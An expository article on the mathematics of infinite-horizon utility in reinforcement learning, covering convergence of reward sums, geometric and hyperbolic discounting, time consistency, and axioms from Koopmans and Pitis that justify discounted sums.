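# When infinite-horizon utility is well defined in reinforcement learning and agent models

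## Agents, reward streams and four ways an infinite sum can behave

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies agents that learn to act from numerical rewards. In many of its models, the agent acts forever, and its score is either an infinite sum of rewards or a single number, called a utility, for the whole infinite course of events. Economists do something similar when they compare endless sequences of generations.

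A sum of infinitely many rewards may not exist. Even if it does, its expected value may not, and an agent may have no best option even when every option has a well-defined expected value. Whether an infinite-horizon utility is well defined therefore depends on the rewards, their probabilities and the options available to the agent.

### The agent and its environment

At each step of the basic model, the agent chooses an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a very general version of this model, in which the sets of actions, observations and rewards are finite and every reward lies between 0 and 1. A history is a sequence of actions and percepts that either covers the first t steps or continues forever. Every finite history is the beginning of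 some infinite one.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, based on the history so far. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept based on the history and the latest action. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of any finite history. For example, if the policy picks the first action with probability 1/2 and the environment then returns a percept with probability 1/3, that one-step history has probability 1/6. Each further step adds two more factors to the product. The probabilities of all finite histories determine a probability distribution over infinite histories, although any particular infinite history will often have probability zero.

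The setup so far allows the environment to depend on the entire past. Most of reinforcement learning works with a simpler case, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. *Decision Processes*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives a small example in which Sam, who is either healthy or sick, chooses each weekend between a party and a rest.

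| State and action | Reward | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, party | 10 | 0.7 |
| Healthy, relax | 7 | 0.95 |
| Sick, party | 2 | 0.1 |
| Sick, relax | 0 | 0.5 |

Following a policy produces a reward stream, which is an infinite sequence of rewards or expected rewards. If Sam starts healthy and always parties, the expected rewards are 10, 7.6, 6.16 and so on, falling towards 4. If Sam always relaxes, they are 7, 6.65, 6.49 and so on, falling towards about 6.36. Partying has the higher running total for the first five weekends, and relaxing has the higher total from the sixth onwards. Over infinitely many weekends, both totals are infinite, so comparing them gives Sam no reason to choose one policy over the other.

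Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, separates episodic tasks, which stop when the system enters a terminal state, from continual tasks, which may go on forever. Both fit an infinite-horizon model if the terminal state leads only back to itself with reward 0. A finished episode then becomes an infinite history whose rewards are all zero from some point on, so its total is a finite sum. Murphy also points out that the Markov assumption loses no generality, since one can enlarge the state until it contains the whole past. But the enlarged process has infinitely many states and never visits the same one twice, so theorems about finite MDPs do not automatically apply to it.

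### Expected utility

Because of chance, one policy can lead to many histories. The standard score for a policy is its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of these histories, each weighted by its probability. Murphy treats the usual goal of reinforcement learning, to maximize the expected sum of rewards, as the case where a history's utility is the sum of its rewards.

The best-known argument for the rule is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about preferences between lotteries, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Suppose that an agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), that its preferences are transitive, that for any option ranked between a worse and a better one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good (continuity), and that mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability,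 never changes their order (independence). These conditions hold if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

This form of the theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes, but there are as many infinite histories as real numbers, even with only two actions available at every step. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a utility on infinite histories has an expectation.

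Expected utility depends on the sizes of utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of 2 or 4, which has expectation 3, with an even chance of 0 or 5, which has expectation 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but gives the second lottery the higher expectation, 5. Giving the same outcomes new, finite utilities in the same order can repair a troublesome infinite utility in some cases, but it will generally change which gambles have the highest expected utility.

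### Adding up infinitely many rewards

Nobody can finish adding infinitely many numbers, so mathematicians define an infinite sum using its running totals, or partial sums. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the total after n steps is Sₙ = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. The infinite sum equals S if the partial sums get as close to S as one likes and then stay that close. Formally, for every margin ε > 0 there is a step N such that Sₙ is within ε of S for all n ≥ N.

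| Reward stream | Running totals | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | Absolute convergence, to 2 |
| 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, … | 1, 0.5, 0.833, 0.583, … | Conditional convergence, to about 0.693 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | Divergence to infinity |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Oscillation |

A sum converges absolutely if it stays finite with every minus sign removed. The halving rewards meet this condition because they are all positive and their running total approaches 2. The gap between the total and 2 always equals the last reward added, so it halves at every step.

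In the second stream, the running totals alternate above and below the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, and get closer to it with each term. Without the minus signs, the sum would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The original sum is finite only because gains and losses cancel, so mathematicians call it conditionally convergent.

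The third stream comes from the simplest MDP, which has one state and a reward of 1 at every step. Its total can be called infinity, but that is little help in making choices. *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of MIT course notes, points out that a policy earning a reward of 2 at every step seems better than one earning 1, but that writing ∞ < ∞ can't justify the preference. The same problem arises in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, which compares an endless supply of $100 payments with an endless supply of $1 payments.

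Oscillation is worse than divergence to infinity because the sum has no limit at all, not even an infinite one. For the rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, …, the running totals alternate between 1 and 0. Pairing the rewards as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … appears to give 0, while setting the first reward aside and pairing the rest appears to give 1, because each pairing skips half of the running totals.

An infinite sum of rewards can converge only if the rewards approach zero. If an agent receives the same positive reward at every step forever, its total is infinite. This is one reason many models discount later rewards by giving them smaller weights.

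A useful test is to add up the positive and negative rewards separately. The absolute value of each running total never decreases, so it has a limit, possibly infinite. If both limits are finite, the sum converges absolutely. If only one is infinite, the sum diverges to plus or minus infinity. If both are infinite, the total has the form ∞ − ∞, and the two limits don't determine whether the sum converges or to what value; the second and fourth streams are of this kind. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) applies the test to expected rewards. It assumes that both parts are finite for every policy and starting state, and defines the value of a policy as the difference between them.

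### Sums that depend on their order

Reordering a finite list of numbers never changes its sum, and neither does reordering an absolutely convergent series. A conditionally convergent series is different. Take the second stream in the table and follow each positive term with two negative ones:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

= (1 − 1/2) − 1/4 + (1/3 − 1/6) − 1/8 + (1/5 − 1/10) − 1/12 + …

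= 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

= ½ × (1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …)

The rearranged series uses every term of the original exactly once, but its sum is half as large, about 0.347 instead of 0.693. In the nineteenth century, Bernhard Riemann proved that the terms of such a series can be reordered to give any sum. The method is to add positive terms until the total passes the target, then negative terms until it falls below, and to keep alternating. There are always enough terms left to cross the target again, because the positive and negative terms each have an infinite sum on their own. The total approaches the target because the terms shrink toward zero.

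Rewards in a single stream are ordered by time, but an expected utility is a sum over possible outcomes, which have no natural order. In the Pasadena game, an example from decision theory, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The probability of that outcome is 1/2ⁿ, so the outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expectation. The sum of these terms depends on the order in which they are added, and nothing about the gamble favours one order over another. Probability theory therefore treats an expectation as undefined whenever its positive and negative parts are both infinite.

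The expected total reward can also differ from the sum of the expected rewards. Suppose a gambler bets 1 on a fair coin, doubles the stake after each loss, and stops at the first win. Every bet is fair, so the expected reward at each step is 0, and these expected rewards sum to 0. But the gambler eventually wins with probability 1 and is then exactly 1 ahead, so the expected total is 1. Each bet adds 1/2 to the expected gains and 1/2 to the expected losses, so both are infinite, a case Lee and Ryu exclude by assumption. When both are finite, the expected total equals the sum of the expected rewards.

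### Four questions about a utility

To ask whether an agent's utility is "well defined" is to ask at least four different things.

1. Does the utility of a single history exist? If utility is total reward, it does not for a history with rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, … forever.
2. Does its expectation exist? In the Pasadena game every history in which the coin ever lands heads has a finite utility, but the expectation is undefined.
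3. Does it compare every pair of policies? A rule that favours whichever stream is eventually ahead for good cannot rank the stream 1, −1, 1, −1, … against a single payment of 1/2, because the lead changes at every step.
4. Is there a best policy? In an example from Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, an agent that first acts at step k receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, so that waiting longer always pays more but waiting forever pays nothing.

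Answering one of these questions doesn't always settle the others. Expected utility can be well defined even if some histories have no defined utility, provided those histories have probability zero under every policy. If every policy has a finite expected utility, any two policies can be compared (the third question), because any two real numbers can. There may still be no best policy (the fourth question), as in Hutter's example, where every policy has a finite value. A ranking also doesn't require numerical values, since two reward streams can be compared directly even when neither has a total.

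The last two questions use some terms from the theory of orderings. A preorder is a ranking that is transitive and reflexive, meaning that every option ranks at least as high as itself. It is complete if it compares every pair of options. Whether rational agents must have complete preferences is controversial; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think they need not. A complete preorder over finitely many options always has at least one at the top. But an agent that acts forever has infinitely many policies (first act at step 1, at step 2, at step 3, and so on), so a complete preorder over them may have no top option.

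In informal discussion, calling an agent's options "well-ordered" often means only that the agent has a complete ranking of them. In set theory, a well-order is a complete ranking without ties in which every non-empty subset has a least element. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … are well-ordered in this strict sense, but the real numbers are not, because there is no smallest real number greater than 0. Most real-valued utilities therefore fail the strict test, but this does the agent no harm. A well-order also doesn't guarantee a best option. The rewards in Hutter's example, 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, are well-ordered but have no greatest element.

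## Discounted sums

The usual way to keep an endless sum of rewards finite is to give later rewards less weight. Under geometric discounting, the agent multiplies the first reward by 1, the second by g, the third by g² and so on, where the discount factor g is at least 0 and less than 1. The discounted sum of a reward stream is

r₁ + g r₂ + g² r₃ + g³ r₄ + …

### The geometric bound

If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, the discounted sum exists and lies between −R/(1 − g) and R/(1 − g).

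The proof starts with the sum of the weights, Tₙ = 1 + g + … + gⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting gTₙ cancels all but two terms, leaving Tₙ − gTₙ = 1 − gⁿ. Therefore Tₙ = (1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g), which approaches 1/(1 − g) because gⁿ shrinks to zero. The i-th discounted reward has absolute value at most R gⁱ⁻¹, so the absolute values add up to at most R/(1 − g) and the sum of discounted rewards converges absolutely.

The expectation also exists, because every history has a discounted sum within the same limits, whatever the policy and the environment. The positive and negative parts of the expectation are therefore both finite. The proof does not assume the Markov property or a finite set of states.

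Discounting also gives Sam, who chooses between partying and relaxing, a reason to prefer one policy. If the discount factor g is 0.5 and Sam starts healthy, always partying is worth about 16.6 and always relaxing about 13.5. If g is 0.9, the values are about 53.0 and 64.7, so relaxing is better. The ranking changes at about g = 0.77. Both totals are now finite, but which is larger depends on g, and nothing in Sam's situation determines g.

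### Rewards that grow

The proof that the discounted sum is finite requires a limit on the size of rewards. If rewards start at 1 and grow by a constant percentage per step, then with a discount factor of g = 0.9 the sum is finite only when growth is below 1/9, or about 11.1%, per step.

| Growth per step | Ratio of each discounted reward to the previous one | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 10 |
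| 10% | 0.99 | 100 |
| 11.1% (a factor of 1/0.9) | 1 | Infinite |
| 12% | 1.008 | Infinite |

The discounted sum does not converge if rewards grow as fast as (1/g)ᵗ, where t is the number of steps, even if their signs alternate. With g = 1/2, the rewards 1, −2, 4, −8, … become 1, −1, 1, −1, … after discounting, and their running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Rewards that grow more slowly can still have a finite discounted sum, even if they have no upper limit. For example, with g = 0.9, the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4, … have a discounted sum of 1/(1 − g)² = 100.

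Randomness can also make the expected discounted sum infinite, even when every history has a finite sum. Let g = 1/2, and suppose that the environment tosses a fair coin at each step and gives a single reward of 4ⁿ if the first head comes at step n. Each history contains at most one reward, so its discounted sum is finite. But the outcome "first head at step n" has probability 1/2ⁿ and a discounted reward of 4ⁿ/2ⁿ⁻¹, so it contributes 2 to the expectation. There are infinitely many such outcomes, so the expectation is infinite.

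Theorists usually rule out these cases by assumption. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any other bounded range would work too, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change which policies are best.

### General weights and the effective horizon

Nothing in the argument depends on the weights being geometric. Let g₁, g₂, g₃, … be any weights that are zero or positive and have a finite sum, and let Gₖ = gₖ + gₖ₊₁ + … be the weight that remains at step k. As long as Gₖ is positive, the value of a reward stream from step k onwards is

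Vₖ = (gₖrₖ + gₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + gₖ₊₂rₖ₊₂ + …) / Gₖ

Dividing by Gₖ turns the sum into Vₖ, a weighted average of future rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does Vₖ, at every step and in every environment. With geometric weights, Vₖ is (1 − g) times the discounted sum that starts at step k.

Hutter measures how far ahead such an agent looks by its effective horizon, the smallest number of steps h for which Gₖ₊ₕ is at most half of Gₖ. The next h rewards then account for at least half of the remaining weight. The table follows his comparison of discount functions and adds a numerical column. In the row for power weights, ε is any positive number. The near-harmonic weights start at k = 2.

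| Discount | Weight gₖ | Remaining weight Gₖ | Effective horizon at step k | At step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | gᵏ | gᵏ/(1 − g) | ln 2 / ln(1/g) | 14, if g = 0.95 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/k | k | 100 |
| Power | 1/k¹⁺ᵋ | about 1/(εkᵋ) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | about 300, if ε = 0.5 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln k | about k² | about 10,000 |

For geometric weights, Gₖ₊ₕ/Gₖ = gʰ doesn't depend on k, so the horizon is constant. If g = 0.95, solving 0.95ʰ = 1/2 gives h = 0.693/0.0513 ≈ 13.5, so half of the weight lies within the next 14 steps. Hutter says an agent with this discount factor won't plan more than 10 to 20 steps ahead. This is a rule of thumb, since 36% of the weight lies beyond step 20, and it takes 45 steps to cover 90%.

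Each quadratic weight 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the terms of Gₖ cancel to leave Gₖ = 1/k. G₂ₖ is half of Gₖ, so an agent at step k looks about k steps ahead. Hutter compares this to people, who at age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

Discount weights can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum. The harmonic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … do this, so they give a constant reward of 1 an infinite value. Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists use to describe human choices, gives a reward d steps away the weight 1/(1 + κd), where κ is a positive constant. These weights also have an infinite sum over an infinite horizon. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) mention in *General Time Consistent Discounting* that raising the denominator to a power slightly greater than 1 makes the sum finite.

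Even when a value exists, the standard methods may not be able to compute it. Many algorithms start from a guess and improve it repeatedly, relying on each pass to multiply the error by at most g. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, point out that with hyperbolic weights the ratio of each weight to the previous one tends to 1, so this guarantee is lost over an infinite horizon. The same is true of the quadratic weights, even though their sum is finite.

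### Plans that an agent revises

An agent re-evaluates its options at every step, and its later evaluations may conflict with its earlier ones. For example, suppose an agent weights a reward d steps away by the hyperbolic factor 1/(1 + d) and can choose a reward of 0.7 at step 11 or 1 at step 12. At step 1, these are worth 0.7/11 ≈ 0.064 and 1/12 ≈ 0.083, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. At step 11, they are worth 0.7 and 0.5, so it takes the smaller reward even though it has learned nothing new.

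An agent is time consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are best by its weights at one step are also best by its weights at any later step. Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a different list of weights at each step. They prove that the agent is time consistent if and only if, for every step k, its weights at step k on rewards from step k onwards equal its step 1 weights on those rewards multiplied by some positive constant.

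One direction holds because multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. For the other direction, suppose that the ratio of a later reward's weight to an earlier reward's weight differs between step 1 and step k. Suppose also that the agent must choose between a reward of 1 at the later date and a reward of r at the earlier one, where r lies between the two ratios. The agent will prefer one option at step 1 and the other at step k. In the example above, the ratios are 11/12 and 1/2, so r = 0.7 works.

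Many models use weights that depend only on the delay between now and the reward. For these, the theorem implies that only geometric discounting is consistent. If w(d) is the weight at delay d, a reward at delay d + 1 today will be at delay d tomorrow, so consistency requires w(d + 1) to be the same fraction of w(d) for every d. Lattimore and Hutter credit the original continuous-time result to Robert Strotz in 1955.

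If the weights are attached to dates rather than delays, any summable list is consistent. An agent with quadratic weights always gives the reward at step 50 the weight 1/(50 × 51), however close that step is, and dividing by Gₖ rescales all the weights equally. The agent becomes more far-sighted with age but never revises a plan. If it instead restarted the list at every step, giving the next reward 1/2, the one after it 1/6 and so on, it would be inconsistent.

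An agent that discounts inconsistently can end up with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter use a version of Hutter's example of the agent that gains by waiting, in which the single reward on offer rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. An agent that counts only the current reward and the next one always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with g = 0.95 compares the discounted rewards 0.500, 0.633, 0.677, 0.686, 0.679, …, plans to take the fourth because it is the largest, and follows that plan.

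Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, reproduced this kind of procrastination in a simulation. Their agent knew its environment and planned by searching through possible futures. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which required passing up the smaller reward six times in a row. They ran the agent for 200 steps with each setting.

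- With geometric weights, the agent always took the small reward if g was 0.4 or less, for a total of 792, and always worked for the large one if g was 0.6 or more, for a total of 33,000. It behaved erratically at g = 0.5, which the researchers attribute to errors in the search. They detected no inconsistent action at any setting.
- With hyperbolic weights, one of the eleven settings produced the same plan at every step: take the small reward now, then start on the six patient actions. The agent never started, and its total was 792.
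- With power weights, it took only small rewards for about 100 steps, then began to collect the large one, and eventually did nothing else. Its total was 15,412.

In this environment, an agent can put off a rational-looking plan forever. With weights 1/(1 + 10d), starting at once is worth 1000/51 ≈ 19.6. Taking 4 first and starting at the next step is worth 4 + 1000/61 ≈ 20.4, and delaying by two steps is worth about 18.4. At every step, the best plan is therefore to start at the next one.

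Small departures from consistency are much less serious. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's loss, measured by its weights at step 1, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from each step to the next. Rounding errors therefore cause little loss, as does cutting off a summable discount function after N steps if N is large. For geometric weights with g = 0.95 and N = 100, the loss is at most about 0.12, out of a total weight of 19.

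An agent that knows how its weights will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always a policy from which no single self would gain by deviating, provided that the weights are summable or that future rewards shrink quickly enough. There may be more than one such policy. The agent that looks only two steps ahead has two. It can take the rising reward at the first odd-numbered step and receive 1/2, or at the first even-numbered step and receive 2/3.

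### The discount factor as a chance of survival

One common justification for geometric discounting treats g as the probability that the agent survives each step. In this model, the agent is alive for the first reward, dies after each step with probability 1 − g regardless of its actions, and receives nothing after death. It therefore collects the i-th reward with probability gⁱ⁻¹, so the expected undiscounted total of its rewards up to death equals the expected discounted sum for an immortal agent. If g = 0.95, the agent lives for 20 steps on average, and its chance of surviving the next 14 steps is just under one half, which is why the effective horizon was 14.

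This argument requires the agent to know the risk of death exactly. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) presents a result by Sozou (1998) for an agent that doesn't. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), so g = e^(−λ). If the agent's prior over λ is exponential with mean κ, averaging over λ gives a survival probability of 1/(1 + κt), which is the hyperbolic formula. The longer the agent survives, the more evidence it has that the hazard is low, so its estimated chance of surviving one more day rises with time.

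An agent's expected total reward can be infinite even if the agent is certain to die eventually. Under hyperbolic discounting, hazard rates close to zero are probable enough that the survival probabilities have an infinite sum, which makes the expected lifetime infinite. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) replaces the exponential distribution over hazard rates with the more general gamma distribution, which gives survival probabilities of 1/(1 + t/b)ᵃ for positive constants a and b. Their sum is finite only if a is greater than 1.

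Uncertainty about the hazard also need not make an agent inconsistent. If the agent learns from its own survival, then at time k its weight for a reward at time t is the probability of surviving to t divided by the probability of surviving to k. This is the original weight times a factor that doesn't depend on t, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. Only an agent that goes back to its original beliefs about the hazard, ignoring the evidence of its survival, will revise its plans.

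When discount weights are fixed at the start, the best policy generally depends on how much time has passed. Moghimi and colleagues criticize Fedus and colleagues for combining hyperbolic weights with a policy that ignores elapsed time. The time-dependent method of Moghimi and colleagues earned higher rewards, including on Atari video games.

The survival argument also assumes that the agent can't affect its risk of death. If some actions or places are more dangerous than others, the model should represent the danger either as a chance of moving to a state with no further rewards or as a discount factor that varies with the state. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Stachurski and Zhang with extending dynamic programming to such discount factors.

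The argument justifies a particular value of g only if the agent faces that risk. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, observe that reinforcement learning researchers mostly choose g for computational convenience. They also report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in humans and animals. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) similarly notes that geometric discounting became standard in economics because it was tractable, although Paul Samuelson, who introduced it, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. Axioms about preferences offer a different justification, which the next section examines.

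### Tasks beyond the horizon

A finite value may still be the wrong thing to maximize. Hutter objects that for every effective horizon, some task requires a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

To make the objection exact, suppose an agent receives 0.01 per step until it decides to invest, then nothing for n steps, and 1 per step forever after that. Under geometric discounting, investing at once is worth gⁿ/(1 − g), and never investing is worth 0.01/(1 − g). The agent therefore never invests if gⁿ is less than 0.01, which is true for every g below 1 once n is large enough. A wait of 90 steps is long enough for g = 0.95, and a wait of about 4,600 is long enough for g = 0.999.

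Discounting can also impair learning. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly between slot machines whose average payouts it doesn't know. Hutter notes that for any g below 1, an agent that maximizes expected discounted reward can settle permanently on an inferior machine. Further experiments would lower its immediate expected reward, and most of their benefit would come so late that discounting would leave too little to make up the loss.

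Declining to invest is correct if the agent's designers actually want to maximize the discounted sum. If they chose g for convenience and care about long-run performance, the agent is maximizing the wrong quantity. They can't fix this by raising g as the agent gets older, since that would change the ratios between its weights and make it inconsistent.

One response is to use weights whose horizon grows over time. In the investment example with quadratic weights, the best plan for a wait of n = 100 is to collect the small reward for ten steps and invest at step 11. For n = 10,000, the best plan is to invest around step 1,111. However long the wait, the agent eventually becomes patient enough to invest, and it carries out its plan because its weights are consistent. Hutter also reports that in bandit problems, and in MDPs where no mistake is permanent, a learning agent with quadratic discounting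 can eventually do as well as one that knew the environment from the start.

The agent's early impatience is dangerous where mistakes are permanent. At step 1, half of the total quadratic weight falls on the next reward. An agent offered either 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 0.9 at every later step, takes the first option, because its weighted sum is 0.5 and the other's is 0.45. Starting the count at step 1,000 would prevent this, but someone would have to choose that number, much as they had to choose g. Kim and Lee's results on universal agents also don't cover quadratic weights, because they extend only to weights that shrink faster than a geometric sequence, which keeps the effective horizon bounded.

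Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter respond by dropping the discount function and restricting the environments instead. If rewards are never negative and their total never exceeds 1 in any history, the undiscounted sum and its expectation both exist. Any preference for early rewards is then part of the environment, which can encode much more complicated preferences about timing than a list of weights can. However, according to Lattimore and Hutter, designers lose a direct way to control how short-sighted the agent is.

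Requiring total reward to be bounded excludes even an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Multiplying its rewards by weights that sum to 1 would satisfy the bound, but this is discounting again, with the same choice of horizon. A bounded total also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. Hutter's waiting example has none, although no history in it gives a total reward above 1. To guarantee a best policy without summable weights, Lattimore and Hutter also require that the largest expected reward any policy can still collect after step t approaches zero as t grows.

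## Preferences that a discounted sum can represent

An agent's preferences can give it a reason to maximize a discounted sum; the sum's existence alone is not a reason. Several theorems show that any ranking of streams or histories that satisfies certain axioms agrees with a discounted sum. Anyone who objects to the sum therefore has to reject at least one of the axioms.

### Koopmans's axioms

The economist Tjalling Koopmans proved the first theorem of this kind. His *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) showed that a few conditions on the utility of endless consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption streams. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) corrects his mathematics and builds its version of the theorem around two of his axioms.

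Let x and y be infinite streams of consumption, and let ax be the stream that starts with a and continues with x, delayed by one step. We write ≽ for "is at least as good as", ≻ for "is better than" and ~ for "is exactly as good as". The model is deterministic.

- **Separability.** The later part of a stream doesn't affect trade-offs between the first two steps: abx ≽ cdx if and only if aby ≽ cdy.
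- **Stationarity.** Putting the same first step in front of two streams doesn't change their order: ax ≽ ay if and only if x ≽ y.

Bleichrodt and colleagues derive the discount factor from these axioms roughly as follows. Stationarity extends the independence of the first two steps to every later pair of steps. With a mild continuity condition, this implies that each step makes its own contribution to the value of a stream, which is therefore a sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …. By stationarity, delaying all streams by one step leaves their order unchanged, so V₂(x₁) + V₃(x₂) + V₄(x₃) + … ranks streams in the same way. Two sums of this form can give the same ranking only if, apart from added constants, one is a positive multiple g of the other. Therefore V₂ = gV₁, V₃ = gV₂ and so on, with the same g each time. Writing u for V₁ gives

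u(x₁) + g u(x₂) + g² u(x₃) + …

The rewards u(x₁), u(x₂), … come out of the theorem along with the discount factor, since the agent started with nothing but a ranking.

The two axioms don't guarantee that g is below 1. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe an agent with g above 1 that prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days but prefers endless bread to endless cake. They consider only streams that eventually become constant, and give an endless constant tail the value u/(1 − g), which is negative when g is above 1 and u is positive. For example, let g = 2, with u = 2 for cake and u = 1 for bread. Endless bread is worth −1 and endless cake is worth −2, so the agent prefers endless bread. Yet T days of cake followed by endless bread are worth 2ᵀ − 2, which increases with every extra day of cake.

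An additional axiom, tail robustness, excludes such agents. It requires that if a stream x is better than some constant stream, x remains better when everything beyond a sufficiently distant step is replaced with that constant, and similarly if x is worse. This forces g to be less than 1.

Koopmans's original version also implicitly requires u to be bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that this follows from requiring the agent to rank every possible stream. If u were unbounded, the rewards of some stream would grow fast enough to make its discounted sum infinite. Their version allows unbounded u but ranks only streams whose discounted sums are finite.

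An agent that cares only about its worst moment violates both axioms. It prefers the stream 5, 5, 5, … to 3, 3, 3, …, but putting a 1 at the start of both makes it indifferent, because the worst moment in each is then 1. An agent that cares only about whether an event ever happens also violates stationarity, because nothing after the event matters to it.

Stationarity is also a stronger requirement than time consistency, which means never revising a plan. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* calls stationarity the more questionable implication of the standard economic model. An agent that attaches the quadratic weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … to fixed dates is time consistent but not stationary. It prefers a reward of 1 at step 1, worth 0.5, to a reward of 2.5 at step 2, worth about 0.42. If both rewards arrive one step later, they are worth about 0.17 and 0.21, so it prefers the larger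 one. Koopmans's theorem therefore gives this agent a reason to switch to geometric discounting only if the agent also has a reason to be stationary.

### A discount factor that varies

Reinforcement learning adds randomness and choice to Koopmans's setting. Epstein (1983) extended stationarity to lotteries by requiring that an agent's attitude to future risks not depend on the past. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) considers preferences over prospects, where a prospect (s, Π) means starting in state s and following policy Π. These preferences must not depend on the time or on how the agent reached s. He adds three axioms to the four expected-utility axioms.

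- **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.** If two policies lead to the same random process from s, the agent is indifferent between them.
- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent's ranking of plans before an action agrees with its ranking after it: (s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) if and only if (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω). Here aΠ means taking action a and then following Π, and T(s, a) is the lottery over next states.
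- **Horizon continuity.** If the agent follows Π for n steps and then switches to another policy Ω, the utility of this plan approaches the utility of Π as n grows.

The hyperbolic agent that planned to wait for a reward of 1 and then took 0.7 violates dynamic consistency. An agent that cares only whether someone ever presses a button violates horizon continuity. Waiting n steps and then pressing it has utility 1 for every n, but waiting forever has utility 0.

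Pitis proves that the axioms imply a recursive formula for utility:

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + g(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

where E is the expectation over the next state s′. By dynamic consistency, U(s, aΠ) and E[U(s′, Π)] rank policies in the same way. Both are expected utilities, so one must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. The constant is the reward R(s, a) and the multiple is the discount factor g(s, a). No axiom requires this multiple to be the same in every state or for every action.

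To show that the difference matters, Pitis imagines an agent walking along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Staying forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. Suppose that the best plan is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one, and that staying on the same path for one step first lowers these values to 60 and 70. If g is 0.9 everywhere, the reward for one step on the high path must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there forever is worth −3 / (1 − 0.9) = −30. The same calculation gives −20 for the middle path. The correct values are 50 and 0, so a fixed g of 0.9 wrongly ranks the middle path above the high one. Every other fixed g below 1 also reverses the order.

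A discount factor g that varies between paths can reproduce all the assigned values. The high path gets a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, and the middle path gets a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875. These preferences don't look irrational, so the example is good evidence that a fixed discount factor is too restrictive.

In Pitis's theorem, the discount factor g(s, a) can be greater than 1, as long as horizon continuity holds. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 and has a discount factor of 1.5, and at each step the agent stays there with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to a state with no further rewards. The first state's utility satisfies U = 1 + 1.5 × U/2, so U = 4. The discounted sum is infinite if the agent never leaves, but the probability of that is zero.

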